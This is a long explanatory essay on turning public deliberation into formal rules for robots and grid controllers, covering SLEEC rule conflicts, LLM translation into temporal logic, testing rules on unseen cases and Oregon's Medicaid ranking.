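An assembly's conclusions could enter at this stage, since Calinescu and colleagues list the public among the possible sources of principles. Members could also discuss the proxies. They could decide, without knowing formal logic, whether a confused person's "no" counts as a refusal.

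### When, then, within, unless

A SLEEC rule names an event after "when", and the robot's response after "then". It may add a condition to the event, a time limit after "within" and exceptions after "unless". Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for the care robot:

| Rule | Formal wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater | Announce the meal within ten minutes, but postpone the reminder if the user is busy. |
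| R2 | when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | Call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. |
| R3, main part | when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | Call for help within four minutes of a fall. |
| R3, exception | unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, make no call for four minutes. |

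A rule containing "unless" may not forbid what readers assume it forbids. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Listeners tend to infer that she won't attend if she is in Rome, but the sentence would still be true if she joined remotely from there. In the same way, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" doesn't strictly forbid opening them when the user is undressed, so a drafter who wants that ban has to state it explicitly.

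Their main example does so. When the user asks, the robot opens the curtains, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Let $a$ mean that the user asks, $d$ that the user is dressed and $h$ that the user is highly distressed. The robot's possible duties are to open the curtains ($o$), not to open them ($n$) and to say why ($s$). The rule then has three parts, and the robot must obey all of them ($\land$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then"):

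- $a \land d \to o$ covers a user who is dressed;
- $a \land \neg d \land \neg h \to n \land s$ covers a user who is undressed but not highly distressed;
- $a \land \neg d \land h \to o$ covers a user who is both undressed and highly distressed.

Specialists also disagree about how several exceptions combine. In Troquard and colleagues' translation, an exception applies only if all the exceptions before it also hold. Calinescu and colleagues define the language so that the last exception that holds takes priority, even if earlier ones don't hold.

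The difference affects a rule for a rehabilitation robot in De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- if the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them;
- if it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do;
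- if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient finishes every repetition but is in pain. With Troquard and colleagues' meaning of "unless", which De Sanctis and colleagues adopt, the robot shows the next exercise, because the exception about too few repetitions doesn't apply. With the other meaning, it alerts the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues wanted to avoid needless interruptions and to leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. But most people who read the rule in English would probably expect the robot to alert the nurse.

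### A fall and a smoke alarm

The robot can't always obey both R2 and R3, though each looks sensible. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and doesn't assent to a call. R3 bars any call until minute 4. If a smoke alarm goes off at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, before R3 allows one.

These times come from the table of rules in Calinescu and colleagues' paper, where the prohibition lasts four minutes. The paper's text gives three minutes, which would also rule out every moment when the call is otherwise allowed.

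More generally, if the bar lasts $b$ minutes and the alarm sounds $s$ minutes after the fall, the rules conflict when

$$s + 2 \le b$$

With a bar of four minutes, any alarm in the first two minutes causes a conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the bar to one minute, so an alarm after the fall would always leave time to call. Any bar shorter than two minutes would do the same, so the choice of one minute doesn't follow from the logic.

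This repair doesn't cover an alarm that sounds before the fall. Suppose the user falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm, and the robot hasn't yet called. R2 requires it to call within the next 30 seconds, but the bar on calling lasts 60 seconds. A robot that always reports smoke within the first minute would avoid this conflict, but R2 allows two minutes.

R3 has another defect. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot treats them like someone who has refused and makes no call. Calinescu and colleagues therefore apply the ban on calling without assent only if the person is responsive. The robot needs a new ability to check for responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and listening for an answer.

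### Who should choose the repair

Several repairs would remove the conflict after a fall, and each has a different drawback. Of the repairs in the table, Calinescu and colleagues proposed only the first for the rules.

| Repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Shorten the bar to one minute | The robot may override a refusal after one minute, even if there is no fire |
| Lift the bar when a smoke alarm sounds | A false alarm overrides a refusal |
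| Allow more than four minutes to report smoke | Help may come later in every fire |
| Treat calls to the fire service and to an ambulance as separate events | The robot must be able to make both kinds of call, and firefighters may enter the home of someone who wanted to be left alone |

Calinescu and colleagues also give the smoke alarm priority over the bar when they describe the implementation, but none of their revised rules includes this priority. If the robot follows it, shortening the bar is unnecessary and takes three minutes of protection away from the person who refuses help. An engineer can easily make such a choice without noticing that it is about values.

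Software can confirm that a repair works, but it can't decide whether respecting a refusal for three more minutes is worth the risk of a false alarm. Calinescu and colleagues want the relevant stakeholders to help resolve such defects. Here, those stakeholders should include people who might fall at home and their carers. A drafter could ask them, "If you had fallen and refused help, how long should the robot respect that, and should a smoke alarm change it?" The drafter would then check their answer for new conflicts.

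### Four kinds of defect

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines four kinds of defect in a set of rules. Its method, N-Check, translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to check whether a sequence of events with certain properties can exist.

| Defect | What is wrong | What the solver looks for | Result that reveals the defect |
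|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot can't obey a rule together with the others | A sequence that triggers the rule and obeys all the rules | None exists |
| Redundancy | The other rules already require everything this one does | A sequence that breaks this rule but obeys the others | None exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot should be able to do | A sequence that includes the desired behaviour and obeys all the rules | None exists |
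| Insufficiency | The rules permit something people want to prevent | A sequence that includes the unwanted behaviour and obeys all the rules | At least one exists |

Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restrictiveness with a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. These rules make it leave within 25 minutes of the fall, but its designers want it to be able to stay with the user for half an hour.

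R1 is a good example of insufficiency. If the user is busy, the robot postpones the reminder, but no rule requires it to give the reminder later. The robot could therefore obey all three rules while a user with memory problems misses lunch.

The rules for the fall and the smoke alarm are each easy to obey alone and conflict only in some situations. N-Check looks for such conflicts by searching for an action that the robot must take within a certain time but that other rules forbid throughout that time. This search doesn't cover every kind of situational conflict, so the rules may still conflict even if N-Check finds nothing.

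The other checking method describes each rule as a process that runs alongside a clock. It then uses a model checker, a program that systematically explores what a system can do, to compare the rules two at a time, whereas N-Check examines the whole set together. Comparing pairs finds conflicts and redundancies between two rules, but it can miss a problem among three rules when any two of them are compatible. The majority votes on the grid failed in the same way.

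To find over-restrictiveness and insufficiency, the solver needs a list of things that people want the robot to do and things they fear it might do. Participants in an assembly or on an input platform could help write this list, perhaps more easily than they could write the rules. A person can clearly express a fear, such as "It must never leave me alone on the floor", without knowing which rule would prevent that from happening.

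### What the checks found, and who took part

Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on 233 requirements for nine systems, including care robots, a drone that detects tree disease and a system that monitors drivers' attention. They report 62 defects in their abstract, but the genuine defects in their results total 68: 38 cases of insufficiency, 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies and two cases of over-restrictiveness.

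More than half of the defects were gaps in the rules, and all nine systems had at least one. The teams most often repaired defects by adding a rule. The solver found these gaps only because someone had already described the unwanted behaviour, so there may have been others nobody thought of.

The conflicts would have been hard to find by hand. Each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three measures, out of 20 to 33, had particular values. The teams had already met to review their requirements, but the software found these conflicts in under a minute per system.

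Eight people wrote and repaired the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All were co-authors of the paper, though none had developed the method. This is good evidence that professionals without training in logic can use such a tool, but it doesn't show that members of the public could.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports that these specialists and a doctor often had to guess what was wrong because the software didn't point out typing errors or undefined events. They also found its display difficult, since it showed the value of every measure at every moment and most of these values had nothing to do with the defect.

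Kolyakov and colleagues improved the tool and tested it with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. On average, the participants took about 40% less time to resolve conflicts than with the old version, and about half as long to resolve cases of insufficiency. These results are encouraging at most, because there were only four participants, each worked on different systems with the two versions, and some of the gain came from autocomplete.

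*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to explain, in ordinary English, the sequence of events that reveals a conflict. The explanation could help an assembly discuss how to resolve the conflict, provided that someone checks it against the sequence.

### Building in the rules and verifying the design

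In the implementation stage, engineers can train the robot on examples that obey or break the rules. They can also add guardrails, which block forbidden actions while the robot is running. Guardrails are separate software, so engineers can update a rule without retraining the whole robot.

De Sanctis and colleagues built a system of this kind for the rehabilitation robot and tested it in 750 randomly generated situations. It produced the expected response every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The expected responses came from the rules themselves, so the results confirm that the software applies the rules correctly but don't show whether the patient in pain should get another exercise.

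Verification checks every situation in a model of the robot, rather than a sample of situations. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The verifier finds a sequence in which five minutes pass between the fall and the call, one minute more than R3 allows, so the engineers have to change the design. But if the real speech recogniser registers "no" as "yes", the robot can call an ambulance against someone's wishes without breaking the rule in the model.

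### How well language models translate English into logic

An assembly or platform can produce far more sentences than a few specialists can formalise by hand, so using a language model for the work is appealing. Most studies have tested this with linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Many verifiers can use it.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents into formulas, five times each. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), describing a basic condition badly (29) and writing a formula that allows violations (23).

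The models did worst on a short requirement that permitted manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of their formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong formula permitted override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when one did. This is the same gap as in the sentence about Ana and Rome, and is particularly dangerous in a safety specification because the formula looks right. The models also did badly on a rule that only the person who starts a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. They often formalised only half of it.

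Breaking the translation into steps makes it more accurate. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model translated 43.8% correctly by itself, and 88.4% when it first broke each sentence into a tree of conditions, which fixed rules then turned into a formula. Even without these steps, GPT-4o found nearly all the basic conditions, so its main difficulty was combining them.

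Accuracy can be much lower when the model has to use a fixed vocabulary. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 15.4% of the time when given five examples, and a purpose-built system was right 27.8% of the time. The general-purpose models often used condition names that were not on the list they were given. A drafter of SLEEC rules faces the same restriction, because a rule that refers to "userInPain" is useless if the robot has no such measure.

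The best models of December 2026 are newer than all of these and would probably make fewer logical mistakes. But a better model can't recover a meaning that the English leaves open. One of Ma and colleagues' requirements called for an action "as soon as possible". The model translated this as "eventually", but the engineers knew from experience that it meant "at the next step". They used a diagram of the tree to correct all 13 remaining errors in the set within ten minutes.

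Time limits are also a common source of ambiguity. In "warn the household and wait for a reply within ten minutes", the limit could apply to the warning, the reply or both. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could list every meaning of five ambiguous sentences. Of the 14 formulas it returned, 11 matched a valid meaning, and its main mistake was attaching a time condition to the wrong part of the sentence. For one sentence, it found neither of the two valid meanings.

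It therefore makes sense to ask people which meaning they intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that one system's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.1% when users could correct parts of the translation. The survey also points out that a new field has no independent answer key. Researchers can compare a formula with an engineer's reference solution, but nobody has one for what an assembly meant by "for long".

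Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a way to check translations into logic without a known correct answer. A model turns a sentence into logic, translates the result back into English, and then formalises that English again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. In trials on Texas traffic and wildlife laws with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. The method is an easy way to find suspicious translations, but it can miss an error in the first translation into logic. If the model formalises "as soon as possible" as "eventually" and then writes "eventually" in its English version, the two formulas will be equivalent despite the error.

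### What the language cannot hold

A SLEEC rule can require an action within two minutes, but the basic language cannot express a limit on the probability of a harm. A drafter would need another formal language for that. Three other limits are harder to overcome.

The curtain rule includes the condition "highly distressed", but no sensor measures distress directly. A heart-rate monitor is unreliable for this because a fast pulse may come from exercise, and a person in despair may have a normal one. Dignity is even harder to measure because it depends partly on what an action means to the person. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true, so a user could be distressed to a degree of 0.6. This suits such concepts better, but the robot still has to open the curtains or leave them closed, so somebody has to decide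 what degree of distress should change its action.

**Open-ended exceptions.** People often add "or in a similar emergency" to a rule and trust others to recognise one. A SLEEC rule can have many exceptions, but a drafter has to list them in advance and connect each to something the robot can sense. For example, R2 doesn't apply if there is a gas leak instead of smoke. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and see a need for formal criteria for when to stop adding exceptions. A broad fallback, such as "ask a human operator", can cover some unlisted cases if the robot can recognise that a situation is unfamiliar.

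**Reasons.** R3 mentions assent but not autonomy, so it leaves out why assent matters. A drafter can record the principle beside the rule, as De Sanctis and colleagues do, but the label doesn't affect what the robot does. Even specialists may disagree about which principle a rule reflects. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academic experts on SLEEC methods about the study's nine rules. One rule stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two experts thought this protected the patient's autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement.

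The robot behaves the same way whichever label is correct, until someone has to change the rule. Suppose an unconscious patient's doctor urgently needs the data. If the rule protects autonomy, the drafter should ask what the patient would have wanted, but if it implements a law, the drafter should check that law for an exception.

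## Testing whether the formal version matches what participants meant

Software can show that a specification has no contradictions, but a consistent specification can still misstate what participants meant. To check, organisers have to compare its results with people's judgments on cases the drafter didn't have in mind. OpenAI skipped this step. The second vote in Chain of Alignment covered only the wording of objectives, and people can approve wording without noticing what it permits.

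### A test on unseen cases

Suppose a drafter has written that a household on the medical register suffers harm if its supply fails for more than four hours in any 24. A test of this harm definition could run as follows:

1. Before drafting starts, someone other than the drafter collects several hundred cases from outage records and simulations, and keeps some of them back.
2. Participants judge whether the outcome of each of these unseen cases is acceptable, without knowing what the rule says about it.
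3. Software applies the rule to the same cases, and the organisers count the disagreements.
4. The organisers show participants the disagreements and ask whether the rule or their own verdict should change.
5. The drafter revises the rule, and the organisers test it on fresh cases, because the drafter has now seen the old ones.
6. Once the rule passes, participants vote on whether to ratify it.

One case might be a household that loses power for three hours and 50 minutes every night for a week. This doesn't count as harm under the rule, but participants would probably say it should, since the outages total nearly 27 hours. They could ask for a weekly limit as well. In another case, a household with a charged battery loses power for five hours. This counts as harm under the rule, but participants may disagree. If they learn that the controller can't detect whether a battery is charged, though,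 they may decide to keep the rule as it is.

Participants will also disagree with each other. The organisers could count a case against the rule only if two thirds of the group reject its verdict, and list evenly split cases separately. They should choose this threshold before the test.

### How many cases are enough

The calculation is the same as for testing the controllers, with cases in place of years. If $n$ randomly drawn cases contain no disagreement, the 95% upper limit on the rule's true rate of disagreement is

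$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 60 cases, the limit is 4.9%. A limit of 1% takes 299 cases.

Even if the rule matches participants' judgments in all 60 cases, it could therefore still be wrong in up to one case in 20. One disagreement raises that limit to 7.7%. Fewer than 60 cases may be useful for detecting a particular kind of mistake. If the rule permits the outcome in only 40 of the 60, only those 40 can show that it permits too much, and the limit for that mistake is about 7%.

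Repeated attempts weaken the result further. A rule that is wrong 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing a 60-case test by luck. If the drafter tries ten versions, all with this same error rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. The organisers should fix the number of attempts in advance, or at least publish the failed attempts.

### Rare and new situations

A low rate of disagreement is weak evidence of how a rule performs in rare situations, where safety rules matter most. If one case in 1,000 involves both a storm and a failed substation, and the rule gives the wrong verdict in all of these cases, they add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall rate of disagreement. There is also a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 cases would include none of them. To test the rule on 300 such cases, the organisers would need to draw about 300,000 at random.

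Testers can reduce the problem by sampling each type of situation separately. With five types, testing 60 cases of each and finding no mismatches puts an upper limit of about 5% on the mismatch rate for each type. But each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so to be 95% confident in all five at once, testers need about 90 cases of each with no mismatches.

This doesn't help with situations nobody has thought of, because the limit applies only to the collection the organisers drew the cases from. For example, cases from last year's records can't show how the rule handles a kind of failure that first happens next year.

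The controller may make matters worse, since it doesn't choose actions at random. If the rule wrongly permits 1% of possible actions, a controller that compares 300 of them will have about three bad ones to choose from. Those three may well be the cheapest because they skimp on the protection people wanted. The controller could then choose a bad action most of the time, even though the test correctly estimated the error rate at 1%.

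Organisers should also deliberately search for cases the rule gets wrong. They can ask participants and engineers to invent cases where they expect it to fail, or use a solver to produce pairs of cases just inside and just outside a limit. These cases are useful for finding faults, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate what percentage of cases the rule gets wrong.

### Verdicts that move

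People sometimes answer the same moral question differently a few days later, so participants' verdicts are not the fixed target this section has assumed so far. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants attended ten sessions over two weeks and saw some pairs of patients in every session. The analysis covered 19 of the 30 people recruited for one sample and 52 of the 82 recruited for the other. On uncontroversial pairs, people gave an answer other than their usual one only about 1% of the time. On controversial pairs, the rate was 10–18% according to the paper's summary and 10–14% according to its detailed results.

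*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found much the same among 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Every session showed them the same six pairs of patients twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and they were less consistent when each patient had more points in their favour. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so 34–38% of the time. The figure for the public may be higher, because the 404 were the participants, out of 1,410, who passed every attention check and kept coming back, and they were probably more careful than the rest.

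If a participant strays from their settled answers 10% of the time, even a rule that perfectly captures those answers will disagree with that person on about six of 60 cases, and has only about a 1 in 550 chance of matching all 60. If 15 people judge each case, share the same settled answer and stray independently, the majority is wrong in only about one in 30,000 cases. But people often have no shared answer on hard cases, and then a larger group measures the split more reliably but doesn't remove it.

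Unstable answers also make it harder to infer a rule from past verdicts. Keswani and colleagues trained models on 80% of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. Their main model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For the least stable group, errors also generally grew with time since training.

To save participants' time, a drafter might let software choose each question based on earlier answers, a method called active learning. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 50 simulated people per setting, who each answered up to 50 questions. The method beat random questions when preferences were stable. When preferences changed partway through and the cases had ten features, it often did no better than random questions, and sometimes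 worse, because it kept relying on outdated answers. It also lost most of its advantage when the simulated people reasoned in a way the software did not account for. A simulation can't show how often real people behave like this, but the results are a good reason to be cautious about using active learning during drafting. The final test has to use random cases anyway.

### Noise or a change of mind

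Drafters should accept a change in a participant's answer when it comes from learning something relevant. For example, a participant might accept a five-hour outage, then reject it after hearing from a ventilator user that old batteries fail early. But if another participant says yes on Monday, no on Wednesday and yes on Friday, and can't say why, a drafter shouldn't treat any of the three answers as that person's view.

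Keswani and colleagues found that participants whose choices were more consistent relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and choices alone often can't distinguish the two. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of the same kind of decision, also records participants changing opinions they had already expressed, and questions the usual assumption that preferences are stable.

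Organisers therefore need to ask for reasons as well as verdicts. A change of mind is more likely to be considered if the person can say what prompted it, still holds the new view a week later, and applies it to similar cases, such as an outage that affects an oxygen machine instead of a ventilator. In that case, organisers should use the later verdict. If the person keeps changing their answer without giving a reason, organisers can record them as undecided on that case.

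Testing can itself change participants' judgments. When organisers show people that the rule's verdict differs from theirs, some may change their answer only because the rule looks official. To check for this, organisers can include a few cases where the rule actually agreed with the participant, show the opposite verdict, and tell participants afterwards. If people change their answers just as often in these cases, their agreement with the real rule is little evidence that it matches what they meant.

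### Oregon's ranking of health services

Oregon's Medicaid reform is an example of what can happen when a formula built from public input is first applied to real cases. The state wanted Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to cover more people by paying for fewer treatments. In 1989 it created a commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four representatives of purchasers and consumers to rank treatments by importance. The legislature would then decide how far down the list to fund. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan, reports 12 public hearings, about 50 focus groups and a telephone survey of 1,001 people.

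In simplified form, the commission's formula gave each treatment this score, and a lower score meant a higher place on the list:

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{years of benefit} \times (\text{well-being with treatment} - \text{well-being without it})}$$

The survey supplied the values for well-being. People rated conditions from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health), and analysts turned the ratings into the amount that each condition takes away from perfect health, which counts as 1. The US Office of Technology Assessment examined the results in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992). It found that 38% of people had given some logically inconsistent answers, and eight had rated the best state of health below the worst. It also compared Oregon's figures with those from an earlier survey in California:

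| Condition | Taken away in Oregon | Taken away in California |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses or contact lenses | 0.055 | 0.101 |
| Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | 0.114 | 0.407 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | 0.370 | 0.290 |
| Being in bed, or in a wheelchair someone else controls | 0.560 | 0.077 |

Oregon's scoring system rated an upset stomach as three times as bad as a coma, which Oregonians almost certainly didn't believe. Interviewers had asked them to rate the life of someone who was in a nursing home, confined to bed, unable to eat without help and subject to blackouts, and then the same life without the blackouts. Analysts used the difference as the score for losing consciousness. That difference measures how much blackouts worsen an already terrible situation, but the scoring system also allowed clinicians to apply it to an otherwise healthy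 person with epilepsy. Asking people to compare seizures with stomach aches, a case not used to derive the scores, would probably have exposed the mistake.

The first list was a failure. It ranked cheap, effective treatments for minor conditions, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, above costlier treatments for very serious ones. Baron and Ubel (2001) note in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that surgery for appendicitis ranked about level with dental caps. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the list conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. *Priority setting in health care*, a comparison of eight countries, attributes the formula's abandonment to public outcry.

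The commission then sorted treatments into 17 broad categories and ranked these mainly by public input. Treatments that save someone from sudden death and restore full health came first. Effectiveness and cost decided the order within each category. Finally, the commissioners moved treatments "by hand". Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) reports that they adjusted over 70% of entries this way.

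The Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care* reports that the federal government rejected Oregon's plan in August 1992 because it appeared to discriminate against disabled people. Federal lawyers worried that the public's ratings might reflect prejudice, and the commission had to remove the survey results from its method. The government approved the amended plan in March 1993.

### Whether the correction rescued the public's values

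DiPrete and Coffman argue that it did. The commissioners had attended the hearings and read the survey, so they brought many of the public's values back into the list through their own judgement after the survey was no longer used. The list has also lasted. In November 2025, six of the 11 members of a state work group voted to keep it if the law allowed, according to COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025).

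But the commissioners' judgement is not a record of what the public wanted. Most of the people at the public meetings were health professionals, and nobody asked the survey's respondents to approve the final order. Outsiders can't tell which moves came from what people said at the hearings and which came from the commissioners' own views.

Asking the public to correct the list might not have settled the matter either. Baron and Ubel had people rate 16 treatments online, ranked the treatments by each person's ratings, and asked them whether any were in the wrong place. In the first experiment, 47 of 70 people wanted changes. They tended to move expensive treatments up, although they had considered cost in their ratings and could see it on the list. Baron and Ubel explain that people weigh costs against benefits when they give a number, but look mostly at the benefit when they review a finished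 ranking.

Some of the changes were probably improvements, though. Rating scales tend to exaggerate minor problems. In earlier research that Baron and Ubel cite, people rated a harmless cyst on the hand about a twelfth as bad as death. When Baron and Ubel first asked whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death, ratings fell, and these lower ratings helped predict the changes people wanted. The participants were volunteers from the web, so Oregonians might have reacted differently. Still, the experiments show that a person's reaction to the result isn't necessarily closer to their values than the answers that produced it.

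The commission was right to reject the first list, since some of its weights didn't match the answers they were based on. But moving over 70% of the entries by hand largely replaced the public's input with the commissioners' interpretation of it. That interpretation may have been good, but nobody could check it without the public's judgments on a set of unseen cases.

A method introduced in 2008 cut the share of hand adjustments to under 5%. It multiplies several scores by a category weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care that makes little difference. In the Oregon Health Authority's examples, treatment for schizophrenia scores 3,600 points and treatment for a mild sprain scores 2. The formula fits the commissioners' judgement far better, but the commission also chose the weights, so the fit is not evidence of what the public thinks.

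### What participants should ratify

The Oregon experiments suggest limiting what members can do in a ratification vote. Baron and Ubel advise people who dislike a result to repeat the procedure more carefully rather than change the ranks by intuition. In the grid case, members could accept the specification, reject it, or send a particular clause back for more cases and another test, but they shouldn't change four hours to three on the last afternoon because three sounds safer.

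Most members can't read a formula, and if they vote on a plain-language summary, they have approved only the summary. Organisers can give them a much better idea of what they are approving by attaching the test results, the remaining disagreements and some outcomes that members may not expect. For example, they could point out that the rule about four hours in any 24 lets a household lose power for four hours every day of the year.

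A second panel, chosen by the same lottery, could also judge the unseen cases, because the original members have spent days with the drafter and may have learned to read words such as "harm" as the drafter does. If the new panel disagrees with the rule much more often than the original one, the specification may reflect one group's conversation more than the public's considered view.

### Deciding examples instead of writing rules

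Under *ORS 414.690* (OregonLaws), the commission can add statements of intent to its list where medical codes and guidelines can't convey what it meant. A more radical approach is to use examples as the specification. Participants decide a set of cases, and each later case gets the verdict of the decided cases it most resembles, much as courts follow precedent. The AI & Democracy Foundation's Case Law for AI project explores this way of using public input, but its short description gives no method or results.

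Cases keep details that rules tend to lose. Participants can accept a five-hour outage for a household with a charged battery and reject it for one without, and nobody has to write out the exception. They also don't have to define "for long". The record can include their reasons and how far they disagreed.

The difficulty returns when somebody has to decide which cases are alike. Suppose participants have accepted a five-hour outage for a household with a full battery and rejected a three-hour outage for one with an empty battery. In a new case, the outage lasts three and a half hours and the battery is 70% full. Let $w$ be the number of hours of outage that count as much as the difference between a full battery and an empty one. The distances from the new case to the two decided cases are then

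$$d_{\text{accepted}} = 1.5 + 0.3w \qquad d_{\text{rejected}} = 0.5 + 0.7w$$

The new case is closer to the accepted one if $w$ is above 2.5, and closer to the rejected one if it is below. So someone still has to choose a number, which participants may never discuss. Once $w$ is fixed, a verifier can use the formula. But every newly decided case can change the verdicts on others, so engineers would have to repeat the proof each time. If a language model judges similarity instead, nobody has to choose $w$, but the verifier no longer has an exact rule to check.

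A stricter kind of precedent needs no measure of similarity. If participants reject an outage, the specification also forbids any outage at least as bad on every feature. If they accept one, it also permits any outage that is no worse on any feature. The controller must ask a human about any other outage. A verifier can check these rules easily, as long as people agree which direction is worse for each feature.

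The drawback is that few cases can be compared this way when they have many features. With two independent features, a randomly chosen new case has a one in four chance of being at least as bad as a given rejected case on both. With eight, as in the larger kidney study, the chance is one in 256. Participants would have to decide very many cases, or the controller would keep interrupting its operators, possibly during a storm.

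## Who controls the translation

Testing a rule on unseen cases protects participants only if nobody chose the cases to suit the rule. Every other step in the translation has the same weakness, because whoever runs it can change the specification without changing any votes. A self-interested choice and an honest mistake often produce the same text, so to tell them apart, outsiders need records made before anyone knew the result.

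### From the question to the vote

The grid operator can decide much of the outcome by choosing the question. If it asks residents which district the controller should disconnect first, they can't answer that the operator should buy more reserve power. The operator may want to avoid that answer, or may never have thought of it. A useful record would include every draft of the question, the questions organisers rejected and those participants asked to add.

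A panel may be skewed even if the organiser is honest, because some kinds of people don't volunteer, as in the Swiss assembly. A dishonest organiser can also repeat the lottery until it produces a panel they like. Suppose the region is evenly split over a strict limit, and the volunteers' questionnaires reveal their views. A random panel of 40 has about an 8% chance of containing 25 or more supporters of the limit, but an organiser who draws ten panels and keeps the one with the most supporters has a 55% chance of reaching that number. Drawing the panel only once, in public, prevents this. Response rates for each group show which kinds of people didn't volunteer. The organiser should also publish who was eligible, since people across the border who share the same power supply may have had no say.

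Briefings and seed statements can be skewed deliberately or by accident. An operator could invite only experts who consider long outages inevitable, while a fair-minded engineer could leave out a fact because all her colleagues know it. If organisers publish the material and name its authors, critics can see what is missing, but not how much it mattered. To measure the effect, organisers could give half of the small groups an extra briefing from a critic and compare the votes. Anthropic, which took several of its seed statements from its own constitution, could easily have tested its statements this way.

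An organiser who picks the aggregation rule after the vote can choose the most convenient result, and even an honest organiser may pick a rule that doesn't suit the answers. If the organiser publishes a dated statement of the rule before the vote, others can detect a later switch. With anonymised votes, they can also repeat the calculation.

When an AI model summarises comments, the rule it follows is hidden inside the model. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these 200 into "community impact" or drop them. An auditor who reads 50 comments at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the tool categorised their own contributions and letting them report errors, so that the people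 who wrote those 200 comments could notice if theirs were miscategorised or dropped.

### From the vote to the running system

A drafter who adds "except during planned maintenance" to the outage limit may exempt many of the longest outages. This could be a favour to the operator or an attempt to tidy the text. A version history should link every clause to something participants said and give a reason for each addition, so that readers can recognise a clause without a link as the drafter's own.

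Control over the world model is harder to see. Suppose the specification limits each household to four hours without power in any 24, but the model records only interruptions of at least 15 minutes. A household could lose power for 14 minutes twice an hour, more than 11 hours a day, and the model would record no outage. The proof would still succeed, using the exact formula participants approved. Engineers may have chosen the 15-minute threshold to simplify the model or to make the controller look better. To expose the problem, they would need to publish what each term means in the model and regularly compare the outages it records with those that households report.

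The next point of control is the decision to accept or refuse the resulting specification. An operator can publicly welcome it but quietly leave out the clauses that cost money, or refuse a clause because of a misunderstanding. If the operator replies to every clause in writing, with reasons, others can see both the omissions and the misunderstandings.

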